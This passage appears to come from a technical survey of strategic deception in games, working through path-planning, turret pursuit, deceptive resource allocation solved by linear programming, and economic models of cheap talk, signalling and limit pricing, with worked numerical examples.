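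Suppose an attacker's goal really is A. On each move, he is expected to add *w* times this probability to her goal, an amount equal to *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *c<sub>t</sub>*. Over the whole journey, these amounts add up to her initial distance from A, whichever route she takes, provided she doesn't pass through B. If she visits B and leaves again, he knows her goal is A and protects it for the rest of the trip, so she can't do better that way. Misleading him therefore can't bring her cost below the full-information value. Detours don't raise it either, so she has no reason to refuse one that would help an attacker bound for B.

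The defender's rule uses only which goal was likelier at the start and where his opponent has been, not his current belief about her goal. A planner that tries to distort that belief would be targeting something this defender never has to calculate.

A small open grid shows what can go wrong. Suppose goals A and B are both 6 rows above the start, with A 4 columns to the left and B 4 columns to the right, and their priors are 0.6 and 0.4. The attacker's goal is B, so her full-information cost is 10. For four routes, the table gives both surrogate scores, computed with the simple belief formula, and her cost against two defenders. The naive defender believes the formula and always protects the goal he thinks is more likely. The equilibrium defender uses the progress rule.

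| Route to B | Exaggeration score (lower is better) | Ambiguity score (lower is better) | Cost against naive defender | Cost against equilibrium defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 4, up 6 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 10 | 8 |
| Up 6, right 4 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Left 1, up 6, right 5 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 4 | 5 |
| Left 3, up 6, right 7 | 4.8 | 14.6 | 4 | 7 |

Against the equilibrium defender, the attacker's best route is to go straight up first. This is also a shortest path, so she hides her goal for six steps without a detour. By the exaggeration score, the best route goes 3 columns to the left. On that route, the naive defender's probability for B falls as low as 0.002, but he was already protecting A when it was 0.4, so the attacker gains nothing from the further drop. Against the equilibrium defender, each column to the left adds 1 unit to her cost, because he protects B on the way back. The detour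 therefore makes the naive defender's belief far less accurate without lowering the attacker's cost against either defender.

### When a detour is worth taking

The open grid doesn't require misleading detours, but other maps do. Suppose a road of length 5 leads from the start to a fork. From the fork, one road of length 5 goes directly to A, and another of length 4 goes to a junction. Separate roads of length 3 lead from the junction to A and to B. The shortest distance from the start is then 10 to A and 12 to B. The priors are again 0.6 and 0.4.

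Rostobaya and colleagues divide the B-attacker's route into three phases according to what the defender does.

1. **From the start to the fork.** All of her movement is new progress towards A, so he protects A. Both types of attacker take this road, and his probability for A stays at 0.6.
2. **From the fork to the junction.** The road is 4 units long but brings her only 2 units closer to A, from 5 to 3. He therefore protects A with probability 2/4, or 1/2.
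3. **From the junction to B.** She makes no new progress towards A, and he protects B.

The defender's allocations don't affect where the attacker goes, so his best choice at any moment is to protect the goal he thinks is more likely. He is therefore willing to randomise in the second phase only when he assigns each goal a probability of exactly 1/2.

The A-attackers keep it there by mixing. At the fork, they continue along the B-attacker's route with probability

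$$\frac{b_0(B)}{b_0(A)}=\frac{0.4}{0.6}=\frac23$$

and otherwise take the direct road. In 100 plays, 60 attackers want A and 40 want B. Of the 60, 20 take the direct road and 40 go on towards the junction, alongside all 40 of the B-attackers. A defender who sees an attacker on that road therefore gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each. The route pattern is the same whenever A has the higher prior, and only the rate of mixing changes. If the prior on A were 0.9, only one A-attacker in nine would take the longer road.

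An A-attacker loses 10 by either route. On the longer one, she loses an expected 5 before the fork, 2 on the way to the junction and 3 at the end. A B-attacker loses nothing on the first road, an expected 2 on the second and 3 on the last, for a total of 5 instead of 12. The average loss is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, compared with 10.8 if the defender knew the goal.

The mixing rate matters because the observer would respond to any other rate. If he knew the rate and chose his best response, the average loss would be as follows.

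| Share of A-attackers who take the longer road | His probability for A on that road | Average cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.8 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 8.4 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 8.0 |
| All | 0.6 | 8.4 |

Most of the attacker's advantage doesn't come from detours. If the A-attackers always took the direct road, the average cost would still fall from 10.8 to 8.8, because both types share the first road. The detours reduce it by another 0.8. An A-attacker who takes a detour lowers the probability the defender assigns to her true goal from 0.6 to 0.5, whereas the direct road would have raised it to 1, so she is deceiving him in Sobel's sense. She gains nothing herself, and the benefit goes to the B-attackers, much as it went to players with red cards in the poker game.

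If every A-attacker took the longer road, the defender would learn nothing from the choice of road and would keep protecting A. This would lower the B-attackers' cost further, to 3, but the A-attackers' cost would be 12, and the average cost would rise.

### How the scores compare with equilibrium play

Rostobaya and colleagues compared strategies by their value of information (VoI), the proportion of the full-information cost that the attacker saves:

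$$\text{VoI}=\frac{\bar U-U}{\bar U}$$

Here *U* is her average cost and *Ū* is her average full-information cost. In the example with the fork, VoI is 2.8/10.8, or 26%. For a given map, starting point and prior, *Ū* is fixed, so a planner that maximises VoI is minimising the attacker's real cost. VoI as an objective therefore can't reward a detour that hurts her, as an exaggeration score can. (Suttle and colleagues use the term differently, for what the observer's information is worth to him.)

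The first comparison used a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles and priors of 0.6 and 0.4. The likelier type was 15 steps from her goal, and neither exaggeration nor ambiguity could bring her cost below 15. The average equilibrium cost was 11.4, so the other type's cost must have been 6 (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 6 = 11.4). The exaggerated and ambiguous routes both gave this second type a higher cost.

The naive defender placed an average of 11 units at the true goal, worse than the equilibrium defender's 11.4, even though the attacker hadn't changed her play to exploit him. When the attacker's goal was the more likely one, she lost only 5 on the longer of her two routes against him.

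Rostobaya and colleagues generated 200 grids of 20 × 20 squares at each of several obstacle densities, from 0% to 40%. Against the equilibrium defender, both surrogate scores gave a lower VoI than equilibrium play, and ambiguity did better than exaggeration. Equilibrium play could not do worse than the surrogates here, but the ranking of the two surrogates is the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found when they measured how well routes misled people. The open grid suggests that this is because an ambiguous route can approach both goals at once, whereas an exaggerated one adds distance by heading towards the decoy, and the defender uses the extra time. The tasks and maps also differed, so the two results don't conflict, but they show that the more misleading kind of route need not be the more profitable one.

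More obstacles lowered the average VoI but widened its range. An obstacle helps the attacker if it keeps the routes to the two goals together for longer, and hurts her if it makes them separate early. The positions of the goals matter for the same reason. If B lies on the shortest route to A, a B-attacker can reach it before the defender has put anything there. If the two goals are in opposite directions, every step towards B reveals her goal. The equilibrium route from some starting points is therefore direct, and VoI is zero. An exaggeration planner could still send her towards the decoy from such a point, and she would then have to travel back.

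### Hiding a top speed

Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Differential Games*, also object to planners whose objective includes the observer's beliefs. They model a pursuit game in continuous time in which the attackers' top speed is secret. In most pursuit games, a player should move at full speed because moving slower loses ground. They ask whether an attacker could ever gain by moving slower than it can.

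Two attackers approach a circular area guarded by a turret at its centre. The turret stops an attacker by pointing at her before she reaches the edge, but it takes time to turn. The attackers try to maximise the number who get in, and the turret's operator tries to minimise it. Both attackers have the same top speed, which is either slow or fast. The operator knows the two possible speeds and sees how fast the attackers have moved so far, so a single burst of high speed would reveal that they are fast.

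From some positions, the right direction to turn depends on the answer. The table gives the number of attackers who get in.

| The turret first turns | Attackers are slow | Attackers are fast |
|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 0 | 2 |
| Anticlockwise | 1 | 1 |

Fast attackers can hide their speed by moving exactly as slow attackers do. Shishika and colleagues call this an information-limiting strategy. In the version they use, both types move at the slow speed but in the direction that would be best for a fast attacker. The operator can keep both options open for a while, but he has to guess between them before he can stop anyone.

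The attackers risk nothing by trying to mislead the operator from these positions. Fast attackers can be sure of getting one attacker in, and if the operator guesses that they are slow, they can speed up and both get in. Slow attackers can't be sure of getting anyone in, but one of them may succeed if the operator guards against fast attackers.

Shishika and colleagues give the operator no prior probabilities, so they don't calculate an average gain. If slow and fast attackers were equally likely, an average of one attacker would get in whichever way he turned. If he knew their speed, he could stop both attackers when they were slow and one of the two when they were fast, so an average of half an attacker would get in. Hiding their speed would therefore double the number expected to get in. If he thought they were probably slow, he would turn clockwise, and only fast attackers would gain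 from hiding their speed.

The gain depends on the starting position, as it does in the path-planning game. In some positions, the turret can stop both attackers even if they are fast, or can stop exactly one at either speed. In others, the operator faces a conflict at first, but before he has to guess the attackers' speed, he can turn towards one of them and reach a position where she is the right one to stop first at either speed. The attackers then gain nothing from knowing their own speed.

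## How is purposeful deception computed in a resource allocation game?

In the path-planning and pursuit games, the attacker holds the secret, but in Pan and colleagues' Deceptive Resource Allocation Game, the defender holds it and can protect decoys to draw the attacker away from the real asset.

### The rules

The game takes place on a graph, which is a set of places joined by roads. Chance picks the real asset from a list of candidates, and only the defender sees the result. At each step, the attacker chooses a road and the defender chooses a candidate to put resources on. They choose at the same moment and then see each other's choices. A road of length *w* gives the defender time to place *w* units. The game ends when the attacker reaches any candidate, real or decoy, or runs out of time.

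Write θ for the real asset, *v<sub>t</sub>* for the asset she protects at step *t*, and *w<sub>t</sub>* for the length of the road he takes. Her total payoff is

$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathbf{1}[v_t=\theta]\;-\;m\,\mathbf{1}[\text{he reaches }\theta]$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and *m* is the damage he does at the real asset. The attacker wants this total to be as low as possible. Resources on a decoy earn her nothing. Neither player sees any payoffs during the game, because the attacker could work out the real asset from them.

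Entering a decoy ends the game, so the attacker gets only one guess. Deception would probably be worth less to the defender if the attacker could leave and try another site.

τ<sub>*h*</sub><sup>θ</sup>(*v*) is the probability that a defender of type θ protects asset *v* after history *h*. After each step, the attacker updates his belief by Bayes' rule, using these probabilities in place of the signal probabilities. Only the defender's allocations affect the update, because the attacker learns nothing from his own moves. But his moves affect what she does next, since protecting a decoy may make sense when he is in one place and not in another. Both players therefore shape the history he learns from. In the game Rostobaya and colleagues studied, by contrast, the informed player produced the whole signal herself by moving.

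### A 4 × 4 grid

Pan and colleagues work through one example, a 4 × 4 grid with some blocked cells and two candidates, Asset 0 and Asset 1. The prior is 0.2 on Asset 0 and 0.8 on Asset 1. Every step has length 1, the damage *m* is 25, and the horizon is 10. The attacker needs at least six steps to reach Asset 0 and four to reach Asset 1. He can take the same first three steps towards either asset, to cell 9, so he doesn't have to choose between them until he gets there.

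If both players knew the real asset, he would walk straight to it while she protected it at every step. She would get 6 − 25 = −19 if the asset was Asset 0 and 4 − 25 = −21 if it was Asset 1. Her full-information value is the weighted average, 0.2 × (−19) + 0.8 × (−21) = −20.6.

When only she knows which asset is real, she randomises her first allocation. If Asset 0 is real, she protects it with probability 0.71. If Asset 1 is real, she protects Asset 0 anyway with probability 0.16. Multiplying these by the prior gives the probability of each combination of real asset and first allocation.

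| | She first protects Asset 0 | She first protects Asset 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asset 0 is real** | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.2 |
| **Asset 1 is real** | 0.128 | 0.672 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |

If the attacker sees her protect Asset 0, his belief that it is real rises from 0.2 to 0.142/0.27, or about 0.53. If he sees her protect Asset 1, his belief in Asset 0 falls to 0.058/0.73, or about 0.08. In about 13 of 100 plays, Asset 1 is real but her first allocation protects Asset 0, which cuts his belief in Asset 1 from 0.8 to 0.47.

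After starting on Asset 0, she keeps protecting it for the next two steps, whichever asset is real. He learns nothing from those allocations, so he still gives Asset 0 a probability of 0.53 when he reaches cell 9.

### Why she aims for 0.53

Asset 1 is one step up from cell 9, and Asset 0 is three steps away by the route to the left. The defender's total payoffs, including the three units she has already placed, are as follows.

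| The attacker's choice | Asset 0 is real | Asset 1 is real |
|---|---|---|
| Left, towards Asset 0 | −19 | 1 |
| Up, into Asset 1 | 4 | −25 |

The payoff is 1 because a defender of Asset 1 has to keep up the pretence after the attacker turns left. If she protected Asset 1 straight away, he would realise his mistake and turn back. She does better by staying on the decoy until his last step, when he can no longer react, and then placing a single unit on Asset 1.

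Let *p* be his belief in Asset 0. The two moves are equally good for him when

$$-19p+1(1-p)=4p-25(1-p)$$

The left side is 1 − 20*p* and the right side is 29*p* − 25, so 49*p* = 26 and *p* = 26/49, or about 0.53. Her first allocation brings him to this belief. The next table shows what she would expect at other beliefs with the same four payoffs.

| His belief in Asset 0 at cell 9 | Her payoff if he goes left | Her payoff if he goes up | What he does | Her payoff |
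|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3 | −19.2 | Up | −19.2 |
| 0.4 | −7 | −13.4 | Up | −13.4 |
| 0.5 | −9 | −10.5 | Up | −10.5 |
| 26/49 | −9.6 | −9.6 | Either | −9.6 |
| 0.6 | −11 | −7.6 | Left | −11 |
| 0.8 | −15 | −1.8 | Left | −15 |

Her payoff is highest when his belief leaves him indifferent between his moves, as the poker player's was. That belief is not 1/2, which a planner designed to maximize ambiguity about the real asset would aim for. At 1/2 he would still go up every time, because he loses more from a wrong guess when Asset 1 is real.

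The probabilities 0.71 and 0.16 follow from the two beliefs the defender wants to produce. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the splitting formula from repeated games to games in which the players move continuously. The beliefs average 0.2 if 26/49 occurs in about 26.7% of plays and 0.08 in the rest. Under the formula, a defender of Asset 0 then protects it with probability (26/49 × 0.267)/0.2 = 0.71, and a defender of Asset 1 protects Asset 0 with probability (23/49 × 0.267)/0.8 = 0.16.

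The attacker also mixes. A defender of Asset 1 can guarantee herself at least −21 by protecting it throughout. Starting on the decoy gets her −25 when the attacker doesn't go left, so she will do it only if he goes left at least 4/26 of the time, or about 15%. The equilibrium value of the game implies that he goes left about 16% of the time.

### Why belief times policy is a problem

These numbers are much harder to find than to check, because the defender's policy and the attacker's beliefs depend on each other. Pan and colleagues avoid alternating between the two by writing the whole game as one linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of those unknowns.

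The obvious unknowns are the defender's probabilities at each step, but they don't give a linear program. Suppose a defender of Asset 0 protects it at both of the first two steps. What she earns at the second step enters the average with the weight

$$b_0(0)\times\tau_{\text{first}}\times\tau_{\text{second}}$$

where *b*<sub>0</sub>(0) is the prior on Asset 0. The two τs are both unknown and they multiply each other. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives this product as the reason why step-by-step probabilities are unsuitable for linear or convex optimisation.

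For example, suppose one plan always protects Asset 0 and another never does. A defender who tosses a coin once to choose a plan protects Asset 0 twice in a row half the time. If she instead averages the two plans' probabilities at each step, she protects it with probability 1/2 each time, so she protects it twice in a row only a quarter of the time.

### Joint probabilities

The solution is to treat the whole product as the unknown. Define

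$$z_{h_0}^{\theta}(v)=b_0(\theta)\,\tau_{h_0}^{\theta}(v)\qquad\text{and}\qquad z_{h'}^{\theta}(v')=P\,z_h^{\theta}(v)\,\tau_{h'}^{\theta}(v')$$

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the start of the game, *h′* is the history that follows *h* once she has protected *v* and the attacker has moved, and *P* is the probability that his chosen move takes him to his position in *h′*. At the first step, the *z*s are the four probabilities in the table of first allocations. Each later *z* is the probability that θ is real and she makes a particular sequence of allocations, assuming the attacker makes the moves in the corresponding history.

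The computer chooses the *z*s directly, subject to three conditions:

- None of them is negative.
- At the start, the *z*s for each type add up to its prior.
- After any later history, the *z*s for each type add up to *P* times the *z* of the allocation that led there.

In the grid, for instance, a defender of Asset 1 who starts on Asset 0 has a total of 0.128 to divide between her second allocations on that branch, and she puts all of it on Asset 0 again. Every condition is now a sum and no longer contains products.

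The program also needs to allow for the attacker's replies. For each history it has a number ℓ<sub>*h*</sub>, her payoff from that point on if he replies as well as he can, already weighted by the probability of getting there. Write *r<sup>θ</sup>*(*u*, *v*) for her payoff at a single step when he makes move *u* and she protects *v*. For every move *u* available to him,

$$\ell_h\;\le\;\sum_{\theta}\sum_{v}r^{\theta}(u,v)\,z_h^{\theta}(v)\;+\sum_{h'\text{ after }u}\ell_{h'}$$

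The computer maximizes ℓ at the start of the game. Because the inequality has to hold for each of his moves, ℓ<sub>*h*</sub> can't exceed what she gets after the move that is worst for her.

Dividing then recovers her policy:

$$\tau_h^{\theta}(v)=\frac{z_h^{\theta}(v)}{\sum_{v'}z_h^{\theta}(v')}$$

In the table of first allocations, dividing an entry by its row total gives the policy (0.142/0.2 = 0.71), and dividing it by its column total gives the attacker's belief (0.142/0.27 = 0.53). The program doesn't calculate the policy or the belief separately, since the table entries determine both. Pan and colleagues conclude that the defender is in effect planning a distribution over whole histories, and that she steers the attacker's beliefs by choosing it.

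Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017), in *An LP Approach for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Repeated Bayesian Games*, had already used variables of this kind, called realization plans, for games in which both players have a private type. The general method is older. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) explain in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* that Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed that a linear program can solve any two-player zero-sum game in which the players remember everything they have seen and done. That result covers this game, so a linear program was to be expected. The newer derivation is still useful because it uses beliefs, which makes clear what the informed player controls.

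The method does fail for some closely related games. Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2025), in *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games*, give the secret to an attacker who plans with a coarse map. The map groups cells into regions, and he has to use the same move probabilities everywhere in a region. The defender watches him for a while and then places one barrier, hoping to put it where his map is too coarse for him to get round it easily. The attacker's policy in a cell is a ratio of *z*s, so requiring two cells to have the same policy means that

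$$z_1(a)\sum_{a'}z_2(a')=z_2(a)\sum_{a'}z_1(a')$$

for every move *a*, which brings the products back. Guan and colleagues therefore have to solve a bilinear program, which is harder. In their simulations, the attacker still randomises his route to hide which map he has, and gains by it.

### The attacker's strategy

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the original. When both have solutions, their optimal values are equal. *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (von Stengel, 1999) shows that in a zero-sum game, one program gives the first player's equilibrium strategy, the dual gives the second player's, and their shared optimal value is the value of the game.

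Pan and colleagues also use duality to build the defender's program. After they remove the products of her own probabilities, her problem still contains products of the attacker's move probabilities and her future payoffs. They hold his probabilities fixed and take the dual of her problem. In the dual, his probabilities no longer multiply any unknown, so the problem stays linear when they let his probabilities vary again. They then take the dual once more to get the defender's program.

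In the attacker's program, the variables are the probabilities of his own sequences of moves, together with a number *q*(θ) for the most that each type of defender can earn against them. He minimises

$$\sum_{\theta}b_0(\theta)\,q_{h_0}(\theta)$$

Each *q* must be at least the payoff its type would get from any allocation. The prior enters only in the sum over types, and the program involves no belief updating. The attacker cannot control what he will learn, so he chooses one plan that does well on average over the types.

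In the grid, the payoffs at cell 9 and the value of the game determine the two *q*s, which are about 0.42 for a defender of Asset 0 and −20.96 for a defender of Asset 1. Their weighted average is 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × (−20.96) = −16.68.

### What the program doesn't guarantee

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires best replies at every point, including points the players reach only by mistake, but the linear program maximises only the value at the start. If the attacker makes a bad move, the inequality for that move is slack, so the program's solution need not include her best play afterwards.

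Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate the problem with a game in which Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses which. Before she guesses, Bob may also give her a second penny as a Christmas present, which would be a mistake. The standard program can return a strategy in which Alice guesses at random if she gets no present but always says "heads" if she gets one. If Bob hides the penny tails up and gives her the present, he then loses only the present. Alice's strategy still guarantees her the value of the game, half a penny, but once she had the present, she could have guaranteed herself a total of a penny and a half by guessing at random.

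The defender's program seems to have the same weakness. Pan and colleagues also have her choose uniformly at random after any history that her own plan rules out, which needn't be a best reply. The value of −16.68 still holds, because her strategy guarantees it against any attacker. Ensuring that she plays well after every history would require a further step, such as the sequence of linear programs that Miltersen and Sørensen use to find strategies that remain sensible after mistakes.

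### How the program grows

The program has a set of variables for every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. On a grid, the attacker has up to four moves at each step and the defender has two allocations, so a history can have eight continuations. Ten such steps would give 8<sup>10</sup> histories, or more than a billion. Walls and early endings greatly reduce this number on a 4 × 4 grid, but each extra step still multiplies the histories that remain. Pan and colleagues call the program efficient, which is fair relative to the size of the game tree, but they give no running times.

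Other methods avoid the full tree by using special features of a game. Rostobaya and colleagues start from a defender's strategy that doesn't require remembering the whole path, but their method handles only two goals, while the linear program handles any number on any graph. *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017) covers games in which only the informed player controls the state. She can then ignore her opponent's past moves, and the program grows only in proportion to the number of moves available to him. That method doesn't apply here because the attacker controls his own position.

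Li and colleagues replace the history with a summary of fixed size. It contains the belief an outsider would calculate about the player's type, and the player's "regret" for each possible type of opponent, which compares what she has earned so far with what she could expect over the whole game. She can then work out her strategy one step at a time.

Ghimire and colleagues prove that the informed player never needs to mix over more actions than there are types. In their main example, an American football team hides whether it will run or throw. These are its two types, so it needs at most two actions at any moment, even though each of the 22 players can move in a continuous range of ways. A laptop solved ten time steps in under 30 minutes, and in the solution the team conceals its play for the first half second. The proof assumes that it doesn't matter which side commits first at each instant.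 This may not hold when both sides choose simultaneously on a grid, and a defender with two assets has only two allocations anyway.

### Changing one player's strategy

To check the equilibrium, Pan and colleagues replace one player's strategy at a time. They report what each simple rule for the defender earns against the attacker's equilibrium strategy, and what happens to the honest rule when the attacker adapts. The other figures in the last column follow from the payoffs, assuming the attacker knows the rule and plays his best response.

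| Defender's rule | Attacker doesn't change | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | −16.68 | −16.68 |
| Always protect the real asset | −16.68 | −20.6 |
| Always protect Asset 1 | −16.76 | −16.8 |
| Always protect Asset 0 | −16.80 | −19.2 |
| Choose at random | −16.85 | −18 |
| Always protect the decoy | −16.88 | −25 |

The values in the middle column barely vary, much as in the same comparison for the poker game. A completely honest defender earns as much as one who plays the equilibrium strategy, and a defender who never protects the real asset loses only 0.2.

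The rules differ much more once the attacker adapts. If the defender is honest, the attacker learns which asset is real from her first allocation and goes to it. If she always protects the decoy, he learns just as much, and she has no resources on the real asset when he arrives. Always protecting the decoy misleads a naive observer as much as possible, but against an attacker who adapts it earns her the lowest payoff the game allows.

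If the attacker ignores the defender's allocations and always walks straight to Asset 1, she also gets −16.68 as long as she doesn't change her strategy. Once she notices, she can protect the real asset every time and get −16. Against her equilibrium strategy, he does worse if he walks straight to Asset 0 (−0.85) or moves at random (−8.32).

### What the 19% measures

The defender's private information raises her average payoff from −20.6 to −16.68. This gain of 3.92 is 19% of the full-information value. Pan and colleagues call this ratio the "value of deception", but it has the same form as the VoI from the path-planning game and measures the value of her private information as a whole.

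The 19% also depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. If she received 25 for keeping the real asset safe, instead of losing 25 when he reached it, every outcome would be worth 25 more to her and nobody would play differently. But the same gain of 3.92 would be 89% of a full-information value of 4.4. This makes the 19% hard to compare with percentages from other games.

A more informative baseline is the payoff she could get without changing his beliefs. Suppose she always protects Asset 1, whichever asset is real. He learns nothing and goes straight to Asset 1, so she gets −21 when it is real and 0 when it isn't, for an average of 0.8 × (−21) = −16.8. No other strategy that ignores her information does better, because he can always take the four steps to Asset 1, and a unit there is more likely to count than one on Asset 0.

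| Who knows the real asset | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Both players | −20.6 |
| Neither player | −16.8 |
| Only the defender, and the attacker sees her allocations | −16.68 |
| Only the defender, and the attacker can't see her allocations | −16 |

Of the 3.92 gain, 3.8 comes from keeping the attacker's belief at his prior. Only the remaining 0.12, about 3% of the gain, requires her to use what she knows. The first-step randomisation that moves his belief to 26/49 contributes only to this 0.12. It makes her slightly better off, so the deception is purposeful by Pan and colleagues' definition.

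This division of the gain counts keeping the attacker at his prior as concealment, not deception. Sobel's definition could count some of it as deception. When Asset 0 is real and the defender protects Asset 1, she deceives him if protecting Asset 0 would have moved his belief closer to the truth. On that reading, deception accounts for more of the 3.92, though she never makes him less accurate than he was at the start.

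The last row of the table shows that she loses 0.68 by being watched. If her allocations were invisible, she would protect the real asset every time and he would walk to Asset 1. If she did the same when he could see them, she would lose 4.6, and her equilibrium strategy avoids most of that loss. She deceives him to limit what her actions reveal, but would prefer to send no signal at all.

Nearly all the benefit comes when Asset 0 is real. Her payoff then rises from −19 to about 0.42, because he usually attacks Asset 1. When Asset 1 is real, she does most of the imitating but gains almost nothing from it, as with the red cards in poker. Her payoff rises only from −21 to about −20.96.

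These proportions come from one small grid with one prior and could be quite different with another grid or prior. The attacker starts 80% sure of either the correct belief or a mistaken one, and Asset 1 is also the nearer target, so he has a strong reason to go there whatever she does. With more even odds, her first allocation might matter more. Pan and colleagues don't vary the prior, the map or the damage, whereas Rostobaya and colleagues tested hundreds of maps.

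Pan and colleagues also do not run a planner that maximises a surrogate deception score, although the one that Chen and colleagues built for dividing a team among several sites would have been natural to adapt. The rule of always protecting the decoy suggests how badly such a planner could do against an attacker who understood it. But that rule is an extreme case, and a planner that aimed for ambiguity might come much closer to −16.68.

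## When does the power to mislead hurt the player who has it?

In a zero-sum game like Pan and colleagues', an informed player can't gain on average by telling her opponent what she knows. When the players' interests partly align, she often could gain by telling him, but he may not believe her. Her ability to mislead him can then lower her payoff even if she never uses it.

### A biased adviser

Sobel and Crawford's model of cheap talk is the standard example. Suppose a manager knows the right budget *x* for a project, but her director knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (in millions). The manager sends a message, and the director sets a budget *y*. The director loses (*y* − *x*)². The manager would like a bit more than the project needs, so she loses (*y* − *x* − *b*)², where her bias *b* is 0.1.

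In equilibrium, she tells him only whether *x* is "low" or "high". He responds with the middle of the range he has in mind, which is *c*/2 or (1 + *c*)/2 if the ranges meet at *c*. A manager whose project is exactly at the border must find the two budgets equally good, so the one she wants has to lie halfway between them:

$$c+0.1=\tfrac12\left[\tfrac{c}{2}+\tfrac{1+c}{2}\right]$$

This gives *c* = 0.3, and the two budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. The messages are credible because she can't exaggerate by a small amount. If her project needs 0.25, she would like 0.35, but saying "high" would get her 0.65, which is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is.

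*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) gives the general rule that each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so she can use at most two here. Once *b* reaches 1/4, talk conveys nothing.

The director's average loss is the variance that remains within the ranges:

$$\frac{0.3^3+0.7^3}{12}=0.0308$$

His budgets are right on average, so the manager's loss is always his loss plus *b*². Here her loss is 0.0408. If she always told the truth and he believed her, her loss would be only 0.01 and his would be zero. The table gives the same comparison for other biases, using the equilibrium with the most messages. Sobel and Crawford show that both players prefer this equilibrium before the manager learns *x*.

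| Her bias | Messages | His loss | Her loss | Her loss if she always told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0408 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.1008 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1733 | 0.09 |

Even a bias of 0.01 leaves them with only seven messages, and the manager loses 34 times as much as she would if she couldn't lie.

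### Why she can't just promise to be honest

Before she sees *x*, the manager would gladly sign a contract that forced her to report it accurately. A promise doesn't work, because she has to keep it after she has seen *x*. Suppose the project needs 0.5 and the director believes whatever number she gives him. She loses 0.01 if she reports 0.5 and nothing if she reports 0.6. The director knows that she faces much the same temptation at every other value below 1.

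A promise to say only which third of the range *x* is in also fails. If the project needs 0.3, "bottom third" gets her a budget of 1/6 and "middle third" gets her 1/2. She wants 0.4, which is closer to 1/2, so she falsely says "middle third".

She is better off without the contract in 35% of cases. When *x* is 0.5, for example, the message "high" gets her 0.65, which is closer to the 0.6 she wants than an honest 0.5 would be. In the other cases she does worse or no better, and her average loss across all cases is higher without the contract.

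She is hurt because she would lie if the director trusted her to be precise, even though she doesn't deceive anyone in equilibrium. Sobel points out that we can read every equilibrium of this model as one in which the sender tells the truth vaguely, for instance by saying "*x* is between 0.3 and 1". If she has only the two messages, she doesn't meet his definition of deception either, since the other message would have ruled out the true value.

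### Paying to be believed

An informed player can sometimes make herself believable by spending money in a way that an impostor wouldn't, as in Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. Suppose able workers produce 2, others produce 1, and a year of college teaches nothing useful. The year costs an able worker 1/2 and anyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to graduates and 1 to everyone else, a less able worker gains nothing by going to college, so only the able go.

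Employers now know who is able, but the able workers keep only 1.5 of their wage of 2. If 80% of workers are able, then without colleges employers would pay everyone the average, 1.8, and both kinds of worker would be better off. The less able workers never pretend to be able in this equilibrium, but the able workers still give up 0.5 to prevent it.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied similar reasoning to limit pricing, the practice of charging a low price to keep competitors out of a market. In their 1982 model, an established firm knows its own costs, but a potential competitor doesn't know them. The competitor would make money against a high-cost firm but not against a low-cost one, so it tries to infer the firm's costs from its price.

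Suppose the firm sells 10 − *P* units a year at price *P*, and each unit costs it either 0 or 4 to make. If it faced no competitor, a low-cost firm would charge 5 and earn 25, and a high-cost firm would charge 7 and earn 9. If a competitor enters next year, a high-cost firm's profit will fall to zero.

If a price of 5 were enough to keep the competitor away, a high-cost firm would charge 5 too. It would earn 5 this year and 9 next year, instead of 9 and then nothing. So a low-cost firm has to charge 4 to prove its costs are low. A high-cost firm would make no profit at that price, so its two-year total would be 9 whether or not it copied the low-cost firm. The low-cost firm earns 24 this year instead of 25, which is worth it if entry would reduce its profit by more than 1.

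The competitor then enters exactly when it would have if it had known the firm's costs, so the low price keeps no one out and only the customers gain.

But the same game can have another equilibrium. If most firms have low costs, a competitor who knows nothing about this firm in particular will stay away. Both types can then charge 5, so a high-cost firm passes for a low-cost one.

| Profit over two years | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
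|---|---|---|
| The competitor knows the firm's costs | 50 | 9 |
| Low-cost firm charges 4, high-cost firm charges 7 | 49 | 9 |
| Both charge 5 | 50 | 14 |

The last row shows profitable deception. The high-cost firm gives up some profit this year, the competitor stays away because it misjudges what is likely, and the firm more than recovers the loss next year. In the row above, a firm also gives up profit to influence the competitor's beliefs, but those beliefs end up correct, and the sacrifice only keeps the competitor from believing something worse.

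### Inflated earnings, step by step

In Jeremy Stein's 1989 model of corporate managers, a whole market can get stuck in this position. The managers raise current earnings at the expense of later ones, and investors know it.

Suppose a manager's firm has underlying earnings of 100 this year. She can add *m* to the reported figure at a cost of *m*²/2, perhaps by offering discounts to customers who buy early. She gains 4 from the higher share price for every unit by which investors raise their estimate of the underlying earnings.

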